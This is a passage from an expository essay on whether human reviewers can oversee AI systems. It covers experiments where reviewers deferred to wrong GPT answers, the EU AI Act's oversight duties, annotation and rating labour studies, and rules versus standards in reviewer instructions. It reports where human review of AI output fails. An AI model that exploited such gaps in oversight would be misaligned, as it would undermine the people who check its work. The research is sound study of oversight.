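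Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if no one evaluates an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions. If they guess on the other 60, they get 55 right on average. A model that is right 60% of the time on every kind of question scores 60. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 40 + 36 = 76. But once the model also knows those 40 answers, the person adds nothing to the score.

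The transcripts don't prove this, because people probably also ask more when a question is hard. In Bowman's other task, with stories too long to read in the time allowed, the number of messages made no difference. Still, knowledge the models lacked probably explains part of the earlier success. That supports the claim that expertise matters, but also suggests that general knowledge will become less useful to reviewers as models improve.

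Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few participants could answer alone. Each of 192 people from Prolific received four questions with two possible answers each, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on Lojban, an artificial language. Participants could talk to GPT-3.5, which had earlier answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Half of the participants also saw the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a very short debate.

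GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. People who could only talk to it were right 69% of the time, significantly worse. Those who also saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. So the participants would have done at least as well by copying the model's answers.

The model got one of each participant's questions wrong, for a total of 192 wrong answers. According to Recchia and colleagues' extended version, participants gave the right answer in 72 of these cases, or about 38%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or worked out the answer by asking questions in different ways. People who saw arguments for both sides did better on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers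 hadn't planned this comparison in advance. Even a short debate may therefore help where review matters most.

The main experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers through Upwork who had all completed a small version of the task. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each one, they stated their initial view, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48, and participants knew that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

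The freelancers with the list got 73% right and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Either group would have scored 75% by always agreeing with GPT-4. After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Many treated the absence of a clear contradiction as confirmation. One participant who couldn't follow a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Participants showed both confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

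The list was a poor guide. Subject experts who assessed it for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the suggestions GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Participants who worked through the list diligently could therefore spend most of their 20 minutes on unhelpful suggestions.

The extended version also describes ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. Their average was 73%, about the same as in the main experiment, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are far too few to draw firm conclusions from, but seeing the AI's answer first may help weak researchers and hold back the best ones, who are most likely to catch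 its mistakes.

These freelancers judged whole questions, with plenty of time and freedom to research as they liked. They still did no better than they would have by simply deferring, so discretion and time are not enough without either expertise or a better method. Poor job design therefore can't fully explain poor oversight. It is less clear whether experts would have done better. Professional experience in medicine or law did not predict better results, but only a small minority of participants had any. The analysis also combined all four subjects, so results on contracts and Lojban could have hidden a doctor's advantage on the surgery questions. Recchia and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to expert judges or to debates with several rounds.

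### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system, according to *Art. 14 Human Oversight* on the compliance site myctrl.tools.

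Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use such systems, known as deployers, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training correspond roughly to expertise, and authority to discretion. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for the police and for border and asylum authorities.

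The Act is much vaguer about how much attention a reviewer must give each case. It doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum detection rate, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A bank could hire a trained credit officer with full power to overrule the AI, then give them 300 applications a day. A regulator could argue that this officer lacks "the necessary support", but would have no numerical standard to cite.

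The Act addresses attention mostly through awareness of automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides the work of preventing this bias. Providers must design their systems to enable awareness of it, but many of its causes depend on the deployer. For example, research has found that automation bias gets worse when people have too much to think about at once, and a provider has little control over the workload at a bank that uses its system. Awareness may also do little to prevent the bias. The freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers knew that some were wrong, but they still grew more confident in the wrong ones.

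None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, providers can keep selling a type and model that was on the market before the deadline without meeting the requirements, as long as its design stays the same.

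The same regulation weakened a broader duty on staff training. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, and don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers thought the old duty was too burdensome, especially for small firms.

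Article 14 also concerns systems in use. The law therefore supports the premise for a person who oversees a hospital's AI, but it gives no comparable guarantee about the people who rate answers during training.

### Can a legal duty make oversight work?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government. He compared their requirements with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and concluded that people can't meet those requirements. He also thinks the policies make things worse, because a government agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off its decisions, and the official takes the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

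Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead. The agency would have to show that comparable officials, given the same amount of time, catch a reasonable share of the errors, rather than just say that a trained official will check each decision.

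If Green is right that people can't do the oversight expected of them, deskilling hardly matters, because an expert would fail too. But his evidence comes from studies of particular people using particular tools, and the policies he criticises often include little detail about how the official should work. These are weak grounds for concluding that no arrangement would succeed.

Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that bad design can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They propose dividing the work among several layers of oversight. A radiologist might correct individual reports, a developer might look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. The radiologist can then miss some errors without the system failing, if someone else has the information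 and authority to catch them. The developer would be good at spotting an error that recurs every day, but a rare error that kills a single patient may never show up as a pattern.

Johann Laux starts from similar evidence about unreliable overseers in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He points out that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and argues that institutions should be built on the assumption that overseers can't simply be trusted. His view fits the deskilling argument better than Green's more sweeping claim, since employers can change both training and incentives. It also means that a deployer could satisfy the wording of Article 26 by hiring qualified people and still get poor oversight if those people gain nothing by finding errors and lose time looking for them.

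## How review work is organised and paid

The deskilling argument's second premise is that companies often give qualified reviewers work that makes little or no use of their qualifications, because they organise much review as low-paid, fragmented error correction. A random sample of reviewing jobs would be the best test of this, but researchers have had to rely on the few firms that gave them access and the workers they could reach.

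Much of the evidence concerns annotation, which means labelling pictures, text or products so that an AI system can learn from them. Some annotators also check a system's output. Outlining a dent in a photograph is easier to turn into a small routine task than judging legal advice, so studies of annotators may exaggerate how fragmented other review work is.

### Who decides what counts as correct

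*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork in 2019 at two image-labelling companies. The one in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods. The one in Sofia had three salaried employees and about 60 freelancers, all refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers also spoke to managers at larger annotation firms and staff at a computer vision company in Berlin, for a total of 24 interviews.

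In one project, a Spanish client sent the Sofia company photographs of damaged cars. For each photograph, a worker picked the damaged part from a list, outlined the damage and recorded its type and severity. The founder believed the client was building an app for insurance claims. Ali, who briefed the other workers and checked their outlines, didn't know what the pictures were for and hadn't asked, because clients' instructions normally contained everything needed for the task.

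This work is fragmented in the sense that the reviewer doesn't know its purpose. Often that does no harm, since reviewers can outline a dent correctly without knowing what the outline is for. But a worker who knew that the app would be used to settle insurance claims might point out that some of the damage looked years old, which someone who only draws outlines has no reason to mention.

Another client wanted faces in photographs labelled by sex, age group and "ethnicity", with seven options for the last. Nobody can reliably tell from a snapshot whether a person is 64 or 66, let alone sort everyone into seven ethnicities. Yet the workers found the job easy, and Ali couldn't remember anyone asking a question about it. The founder said that when in doubt, the company usually did what the client said.

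People in these firms told Miceli and colleagues that quality essentially meant doing what the client expects. An annotation company's error rate therefore measures how often workers departed from the client's instructions. If the client's categories are mistaken, a worker who applies them perfectly still has an error rate of zero.

The Buenos Aires company had one project that gave workers much more freedom. A potential client asked several firms to count the vehicles entering a petrol station on video, and let them choose the categories. The team began by counting everything, lost track, and settled on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Then they had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. One reviewer said they weren't used to this kind of ambiguity, and the quality analyst tried to guess what the client would want.

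Each worker counted only one type of vehicle. This was much faster, but the analyst wondered how to check the counts with only one person responsible for each type and too few reviewers. The client wouldn't pay for a second count. In Babbage's pin factory, by contrast, anyone could check the work by looking at a finished pin.

These workers briefly had discretion and didn't much like it. People at both companies said their work was easier when they had clear instructions, simple software and few categories to choose from. That doesn't fit well with the idea that they were skilled workers who resented the rules, although work that feels easier isn't necessarily more accurate.

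Pay also varies, with no simple pattern. The Buenos Aires workers had steady salaries and benefits, but earned the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, which left them far below the poverty line. The Sofia freelancers were paid per picture or sometimes per annotation. Most were satisfied with the pay, though many wanted more regular work.

### How one job shrank to yes or no

Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli reconstructed ten years of the same job at PriceWise, their name for the Indian start-up that matches products across shopping websites. This history can show whether the job changed, which studies of a single month can't. One of them interned on the matching team for six weeks in 2021, and they held 20 interviews with current and former analysts, team leaders and the team's manager.

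PriceWise tells retailers what their competitors charge, so it has to identify which listings are for the same product. In the early 2010s its algorithm missed many matches, and people found the rest by hand. Five or six of the company's dozen or so employees did this work, in the same room as the programmers. One of them did his matching in half a day, spent the other half learning from the programmers, and later became a data engineer.

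As the company took on more clients, it needed more matching even though the algorithm was improving. By about 2015 the team had 30 to 40 people and was the largest in the company. Then managers began moving work to outside firms in smaller cities and hiring new analysts through an agency. One senior manager explained that staff numbers had to grow more slowly than the business. The analysts who remained no longer sat with the programmers, and it became almost impossible to change teams in the first three years.

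The company also built a product-matching tool. Its algorithm proposed a list of similar products, and the analyst picked the identical one, if there was one. Because everyone used the same tool, managers could combine and monitor the work of employees, agency staff and outside firms. The task still required close attention. A colleague once corrected the intern for matching two skirts that differed only in the colour of their buttons.

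Finally, the analysts' choices became training data. As the algorithm learned from them, more of the job consisted of confirming or rejecting matches it had already made. In 2021 analysts still did both matching and checking, but one expected that only the checking would be left.

Each of these steps made business sense, whether or not anyone wanted less skilled workers. After the last step, however, analysts no longer search for matches but only answer yes or no, so they can reject a wrong match but can't find a product that the algorithm overlooked. The radiologist who sees only the tumours that an AI system has marked is similarly limited.

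PriceWise illustrates deskilling better than it illustrates low-paid, insecure work. The analysts had fixed hours and pay, and Chaudhuri and Chandhiramowuli describe their jobs as "not so precarious". The analysts mainly worried that they were learning nothing another employer would want. Nobody tested whether they made more mistakes after their jobs were narrowed. PriceWise promised its clients 95% accuracy, which may well have become easier to deliver with a better algorithm and a simpler question for the analysts to answer.

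### Targets, checks and skipped tasks

For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan interviewed 25 annotators in India, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars. They also interviewed ten managers of annotation projects and twelve AI practitioners who use the results. All three researchers worked for Google, which buys a lot of this work, but their account of the work is unflattering.

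All 25 annotators had studied engineering or technology at university. Employers required a degree, and job interviews often included a programming test, although none of the annotators had to program at work. Employers valued experience less. One annotator said that companies preferred beginners for long projects because beginners cost less. Braverman had wondered why work was becoming duller as education rose, and these firms are an example, since they required degrees for dull work.

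Managers typically set a daily target by measuring how much a group of annotators could do on a sample, and raised it once most people could reach it. One annotator's target rose from 30 images a day to 65 over a few weeks. The person checking the work had a target of 250 images a day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about seven minutes to label an image and less than two to check it. Time spent correcting images rejected the day before didn't count towards the target. One annotator complained that the target was the same for labelling every pixel of a street scene as for much quicker techniques.

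The firms checked labels in three rounds. They had one checker for every four or five annotators, who examined every label. A senior checker then looked at a random sample, and a project manager did a final check before delivery. After these checks, about 98% of labels were correct by the client's standards, which is evidence against the view that routine, closely timed work must produce poor results.

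This is again partly because the client defines what is correct. One client rejected a set of images because the annotators hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the original instructions hadn't asked for. One annotator pointed out that the distinction sometimes didn't matter, for instance when a fence kept the car away from both. His comment changed nothing and made him look lazy. He understood what the labels were for but had no way to use that knowledge in the job.

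Another annotator looked through a whole folder of images before labelling the first one. His training hadn't taught him to do this, but he believed it prevented mistakes. If he was right, a company that handed out the same images one at a time would lose some accuracy without anyone becoming less skilled. This is one worker's opinion, but it would be easy to test.

For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) spent 160 hours in 2022 observing two annotation centres in smaller Indian towns, and talked to 30 annotators and 15 team leaders and managers. The centres' work included checking road signs that an AI system had recognised. One team also helped identify what customers had taken from a shop without tills when the shop's automated system could not.

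Team leaders in almost every project tracked output by the hour, and one told annotators that they could leave for lunch only if they had done 25 items an hour. The centres negotiated these targets with clients, who had more bargaining power. In one project the team found that 50 items an hour was realistic, but the client wanted 60 or 70. A senior manager complained that clients also ignored fatigue. A target based on somebody's first hour with a new task doesn't account for how tired they will be after doing it all day for three weeks.

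Annotators also protected their accuracy scores. One annotator couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game, and neither could the colleagues who came to help. A colleague recommended skipping it because a drop in accuracy would mean a meeting and a lecture.

Suppose 90 items out of 100 are easy and annotators get 99% of them right, but they get only 60% right on the ten hard ones. Their overall accuracy is about 95%. If they skip all the hard items, it rises to 99%, although their judgment hasn't improved. Skipping is sensible if a more knowledgeable person then deals with the item. If nobody does, the score rises only because it excludes the hard items.

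Still, work that looks fragmented in a spreadsheet may be less so in the office. When an adult with three children went round the shop without tills, the children grabbed things from the shelves and the adult put many of them back. Three or four annotators each followed one child on video, then worked out as a group what the family had left with. They could split up the task and still understand the whole visit because they sat next to each other and could talk. The centre's records credited each task to one person, so this cooperation didn't appear in anyone's score. Annotators also often turned their screens towards a neighbour to ask for an opinion, which somebody rating answers alone at home can't easily do.

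One of the centres checked every item in the shop project at its own expense, although the client hadn't asked for it. Managers hoped the results would persuade the client to pay for checkers later. Competition for contracts can therefore lead to more review as well as less.

### What American data workers report

The main evidence that these conditions extend beyond low-wage countries is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. It is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. Many of the respondents rated search results or chatbot answers, which is closer to the review work that matters for oversight than outlining cars is.

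Respondents' median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Part-time employees had a median of $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned around $21. About two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said their employer paid them when there was nothing to do. A person who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours unpaid averages $11.76 an hour over all 37 hours.

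Employers gave 69% of respondents an estimated time for each task. More than half of these workers said the estimates were often too short for accurate work. A worker at Telus, one of the largest employers in the survey, described having five minutes to check whether a video broke the rules when the video might last three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would still get paid for five. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them upwards at least occasionally because of the time limits, so many of them had some discretion but used it to cope with time pressure.

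According to the survey's summary, 87% of respondents regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. That figure seems to include everyone who didn't answer "never". In the detailed results, a smaller but still large share, 46%, said it happened several times a week or more, and another 37% said at least once a month.

The survey also suggests that data workers get less clear instructions than Taylor's machinists, whom he gave exact instructions based on years of experiments. Only 14% of the data workers thought the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy with guidelines that didn't cover many of the answers that came up, and a fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions caused three quarters of all unusable work. These companies timed their workers as Taylor did, but without doing the experiments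 he based his instructions on. Better written rules might help such workers.

The percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for all American data workers. A union that wants to organise these workers helped to produce the survey. It tested the questions on its members, then distributed the survey through social media and worker networks, where people with a grievance are more likely to respond. Contractors on Google products are probably overrepresented. Nobody compared the workers' complaints with the accuracy of their work, so some who thought five minutes was too short may still have given the right answer.

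Many respondents did value working from home at hours they chose, especially if they were ill, disabled or looking after children. Even a biased sample can show that low pay, tight time limits and missing training occur in the United States, but it can't show how common they are. AWU-CWA and TechEquity acknowledge that there isn't enough public data to work out how many people do this work.

### Google's contracted raters

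Google's chatbot raters are the best-known case, though most public information about them comes from workers who spoke to journalists. In 2023, contractors reviewing answers by the chatbot Bard earned as little as $14 an hour and sometimes had three minutes per answer, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, summarising a Bloomberg investigation. Bard later became Gemini. Many of Gemini's raters worked for GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned outsourcing firm that added a group of "super raters" for Google's AI products in 2023, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*.

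Until late 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a question if they lacked the expertise to judge the answer, for example in coding or mathematics. Google then told the firm to end this option, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on internal guidance seen by the news site TechCrunch. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say the new policy encourages raters to judge the parts of an answer they understand.

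A rater with no medical training can still tell whether an answer about chemotherapy is well organised and written in plain English. The danger is that a high rating for clear writing is averaged with a doctor's rating for accuracy. To avoid this, Google would have to record what each rater could judge, and not count a rater's silence about the medicine as approval.

According to Android Authority, Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. If so, a careless rating of Gemini doesn't directly train the model, unlike the rankings that OpenAI's contractors produced for InstructGPT.

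But measurement is a form of oversight too. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's medical answers contain a dangerous error, and raters without medical training notice only one in five of these errors. They would report errors in 1% of answers, and a developer who believed them would think dangerous errors were a fifth as common as they are. Hiring more raters with the same gap in their knowledge wouldn't correct the figure.

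Raters edited and rewrote answers as well as scoring them, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), and many had advanced degrees. A statement about ratings doesn't cover what happened to the rewritten answers.

The workers' other complaints concern pay and job security. GlobalLogic's US raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which draws on a Guardian investigation. One rater described pressure to work faster while editing material on bladder cancer chemotherapy, and imagined somebody reading it in their car just after the diagnosis. Half a dozen people who had worked for GlobalLogic told The Christian Science Monitor in 2024 that the firm didn't treat them as respected professionals.

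The Alphabet Workers Union alleged in a complaint that GlobalLogic had fired Ricardo Levario, a task lead, for raising concerns about pay (Fortune, 2025). Contractors say that more than 200 of them lost their jobs without warning in August 2025. According to HR Grapevine, workers see the job losses as part of an effort to silence protests over pay and conditions, but that remains an allegation.

Layoffs could affect review in two ways, even though they don't make any individual rater worse at spotting errors. Experienced raters take what they have learned with them, and those who stay may decide to keep quiet about a bad guideline as well as about their pay. The press reports contain no test of whether either has happened and no detection rates from before or after the layoffs.

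### Does well-paid expert review escape these problems?

Most of the evidence so far comes from people doing ordinary labelling and rating, but the market has been moving towards specialists. Firms such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI recruit lawyers, doctors and programmers to write and grade difficult tasks for AI companies. Specialists are useful because once a chatbot handles easy questions well, only people who can judge the hard ones have much to add.

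Some expert review is neither fragmented nor badly paid. The specialists who graded work for OpenAI's *GDPval* spent over an hour on each comparison. Even the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment, who mostly weren't experts, earned the equivalent of more than $50 an hour. If the reviews that AI companies rely on most are like these, the premise of fragmented, badly paid work is out of date for the cases that matter.

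However, good pay doesn't guarantee a stable job. *High pay, chaotic scheduling*, a Business Insider article by Bitter (2026), draws on interviews with four people who had trained AI through a new division of Uber, on contracts with Uber and Google. They said it paid more per hour than their earlier AI training jobs, but the article also describes long hours, chaotic scheduling and unexplained dismissals. Two of the four had recently lost the work. Four people are too few to show what is typical, but their accounts show that a company can raise pay and leave the rest of the job much as it was.

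Advertised rates are also an unreliable guide to what experts earn. In the American survey, 53% of respondents said they weren't paid for the tests they took to qualify for work, and a former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing. A lawyer who answers an advertisement offering $80 an hour might spend the first fortnight doing 12 hours of paid work, two hours of unpaid tests, four hours of waiting for tasks and two hours on tasks that expire. The lawyer would earn $960 for 20 hours, or $48 an hour, which is still far more than most raters make.

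Timers, monitoring, secrecy and sudden cancellations don't all fragment expert work. A lawyer given an hour to review a complete contract still sees all of it. The timer is a problem only if an hour is too short, and then it limits the lawyer's attention rather than the context available. Monitoring software mainly threatens reviewers' discretion over how they work. If it counts mouse clicks, for example, a reviewer who thinks for ten minutes before writing anything may look idle.

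Secrecy can fragment the work, depending on what the company hides. A confidentiality agreement may just forbid reviewers to talk about the project outside work. The survey respondents complained that they couldn't describe their experience on a résumé, which is bad for their careers but needn't affect their judgement. But if the company won't tell a doctor whether patients or other doctors will read the answers, the doctor is in the same position as Ali with the damaged cars, and may approve a dose range that a specialist would understand but a patient wouldn't.

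A sudden cancellation may prevent reviewers from getting better at a task, even though the task itself is unchanged. One GlobalLogic worker enjoyed judging chatbot answers for accuracy and tone and had become good at it, but the firm changed her tasks without warning. She now does something different every day, and little of it uses what she had learned.

Some experts in the survey did have jobs that made little use of their expertise. A worker with a PhD said that the company had wanted biology specialists, but that apart from one task they did the same work as people without a postgraduate degree. At Outlier, a non-specialist marked down a business specialist's answer. Workers could appeal, but managers preferred to tell them to raise their average by producing more good work. A former Outlier worker also described testing models by trying to make them misbehave, with a two-hour limit and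 no pay if the model didn't misbehave. Testers working under those conditions learn to favour quick, reliable tricks, although the developer would presumably like to know about the unusual ones.

Knowing how many experts work like this would help, but it wouldn't settle the premise. Suppose an AI company has 10,000 raters on short timed tasks and 200 specialists who each spend a day on a safety test. Nearly all of its reviewers have fragmented jobs, but if it bases release decisions on the specialists' tests, those jobs could be terrible without much effect on the decisions. The raters' working conditions matter a great deal if their scores decide which answers the model learns to give. We would therefore need to know how the company uses each group's judgements, and AI companies publish very little about that.

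## Discretion: written rules against the reviewer's judgement

Annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia found their work easier when they had clear instructions and few decisions to make, and they may also have done it better. According to the deskilling argument, reviewers who lose their discretion miss more errors. But if the people who write the instructions know what a good answer looks like, following the instructions closely could be safer than relying on thousands of individual judgements.

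Legal scholars describe this as a choice between rules and standards. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) illustrates it with speed limits. A law against driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, which anyone with a speedometer can apply, while a law against driving at "excessive speed" is a standard, because somebody has to decide what counts as excessive in the conditions. Rules take longer to write because the details must be settled in advance, but the effort is worthwhile if the same kind of case comes up thousands of times. Standards suit rare and varied cases whose details nobody could have listed beforehand. Facebook has used both. Its public Community Standards left moderators to decide whether a picture glorified violence, while its unpublished Implementation Standards spelled out what to do with graphic images.

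A reviewer's discretion includes the power to interpret instructions, to dissent and to escalate, and a company can grant or withhold each of these separately. Suppose a company asks reviewers to check that an AI system's medical answers recommend seeing a doctor "where appropriate". Reviewers interpret the instruction when they decide what is appropriate, dissent when they reject an answer that the company or their colleagues consider acceptable, and escalate when they pass a puzzling answer to a physician. If the company replaces "where appropriate" with a list of 20 symptoms, reviewers lose much of the power to interpret but could still be allowed to dissent and escalate.

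### An experiment that favours rules

Laux and colleagues paid 307 people from Prolific to decide whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for someone in a wheelchair. One group worked from a standard, which was that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help. Another group had rules that allowed no steps, permitted a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required a handrail on any ramp. The third group had incomplete rules, which left out the 2 cm limit and the handrail requirement. About half the people in each group could earn a £3 bonus on top of their £4.50 pay if they got eight of ten randomly chosen photographs right.

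People with the full rules were right 85.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for those with incomplete rules and 74.9% for those with the standard. The bonus made much less difference, raising accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1%. Laux and colleagues put the relative gains at 14% for rules and 3% for the bonus. People with both the full rules and the bonus did best, at 86.7% in the paper's results and discussion (the abstract has 87.5%). They took 3.4 seconds per photograph, 32% longer than the fastest group, which had the standard and no bonus.

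Rules also improved the detection rate. If we treat an entrance with a barrier as a faulty output, people with the standard caught 60% of the faults and people with rules caught 76%. They didn't do this by rejecting everything, since they wrongly rejected between 5% of accessible entrances (with rules and a bonus) and 14% (with the standard and no bonus).

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that taking away discretion always makes review worse. The instructions affected accuracy about three times as much as a university education did, and about six times as much as annotation experience. Of the people given rules, 56% said the instructions had "helped a lot", compared with 43% of those given the standard. People with rules who spent longer on each photograph also tended to be more accurate. This wasn't true of the other groups, since looking longer doesn't help much if you don't know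 which details matter, such as the handrail.

However, one of the researchers had made the answer key by applying the same rules. Someone with only the standard might reasonably have thought that a wheelchair user could manage a gentle ramp without a handrail, and would have lost a point. The group with incomplete rules did barely better than the group with the standard, which suggests that much of the gain came from the details the incomplete rules left out. So the experiment partly measured whether people knew what the researchers would count as correct, much as annotation firms measure whether workers do what the client expects.

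Laux and colleagues reply to this objection that people with the rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that accessibility isn't a subject on which we want every annotator's personal view. The point about building codes is the most convincing, because experts had already worked out what makes an entrance accessible, and the rules gave some of that knowledge to people who lacked it. But no comparable code exists for judging answers to questions about a divorce. Laux and colleagues also warn that rules won't suit every task, and that standards let specialists use what they know.

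### Longer instructions and better examples

Even when a task has known answers, writing more rules doesn't always help. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues asked 864 annotators to label medical instruments in 14,040 surgical images. Some received short written instructions, some received longer ones with counterexamples and unusual cases, and some received the longer instructions with pictures.

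The longer text alone made no significant difference, although professional annotators had said in a survey that they expected detailed descriptions to help. Adding pictures reduced the number of severe errors, in which an annotation scored zero, by a median of 34% across the five firms and platforms that supplied the annotators. Most of the improvement came on difficult images, such as badly lit ones.

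The handrail rule may have helped because nobody could have guessed it, whereas most people can recognise a metal instrument without reading a page about it. Pictures work more like legal precedents than rules, since the annotator still has to judge whether a new image is like the example.

The choice of annotators mattered more than the pictures. With the same instructions, the odds of a severe error were 0.09 times as high for annotators at professional labelling companies as for workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Pictures reduced the odds to 0.37 times their level with the short text. The professionals differed from the crowdworkers in more than skill, since more of them labelled images as their main source of income. Still, the results on this harder task contradict what a company might conclude from the wheelchair study alone, that good instructions matter far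 more than good annotators.

### When the rules conflict

A reviewer can follow sensible principles and still have to choose between them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an example similar to the following. A user tells a chatbot that they feel tired and can't concentrate. One answer accurately lists the possible causes, including a brain tumour, another sends the user to a doctor, and a third calms them down.

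They then measured how often this happens, using 21 principles for chatbots and two well-known collections of human comparisons between answers, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which answer each principle favoured, if either. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. When at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it, the human reviewers preferred the other answer 29% of the time in Anthropic's collection and 14–20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF.

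Buyl and colleagues call these last choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The figures are better evidence of how much freedom the reviewers had than of poor judgement. The reviewers hadn't worked from these 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of the principles.

More precise principles would not necessarily solve the problem. Buyl and colleagues point out that they can reduce conflicts but leave more pairs of answers to which no principle applies. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that somebody must always decide how a general principle applies to a particular case. If the reviewer doesn't, whoever writes the tie-breaking rule may, which could be an improvement if that person knows more. But when a company records only that answer A was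 preferred to answer B, nobody can later tell which principle took priority or why. A judge, by contrast, has to give reasons that a higher court can examine.

### What rubrics can and can't settle

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists what a grader should look for. Detailed scoring sheets often failed for the Remote Labor Index, but rubrics for medical answers have done better. In *RubricsTree* (2026), researchers compared two ways of grading health advice automatically with the judgements of six medical experts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

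κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 if two graders agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. General principles gave a kappa of 0.431, and specific rubrics gave 0.787.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) shows why it is important to correct agreement rates for chance. Two AI models graded how serious it was for a clinical note to omit a particular fact. Without a rubric they agreed 66% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 59%, so kappa was only 0.177. With a rubric, two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.662. The rubric may not explain all of the improvement, because the pairs of models were different. Of the two clinicians who checked the rubric, one rated some omissions as less serious than it implied, and the other rated some as more serious.

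Experts also disagree about what belongs in a rubric. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers used different clinicians' rubrics to rank the same ten AI outputs. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The median tau between two clinicians' rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.57 across experiments. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put 75% of the pairs in the same order. If a company adopts one clinician's rubric, its grades will probably become more consistent, but all its reviewers will be applying that clinician's opinion.

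### What a disagreement can tell a company

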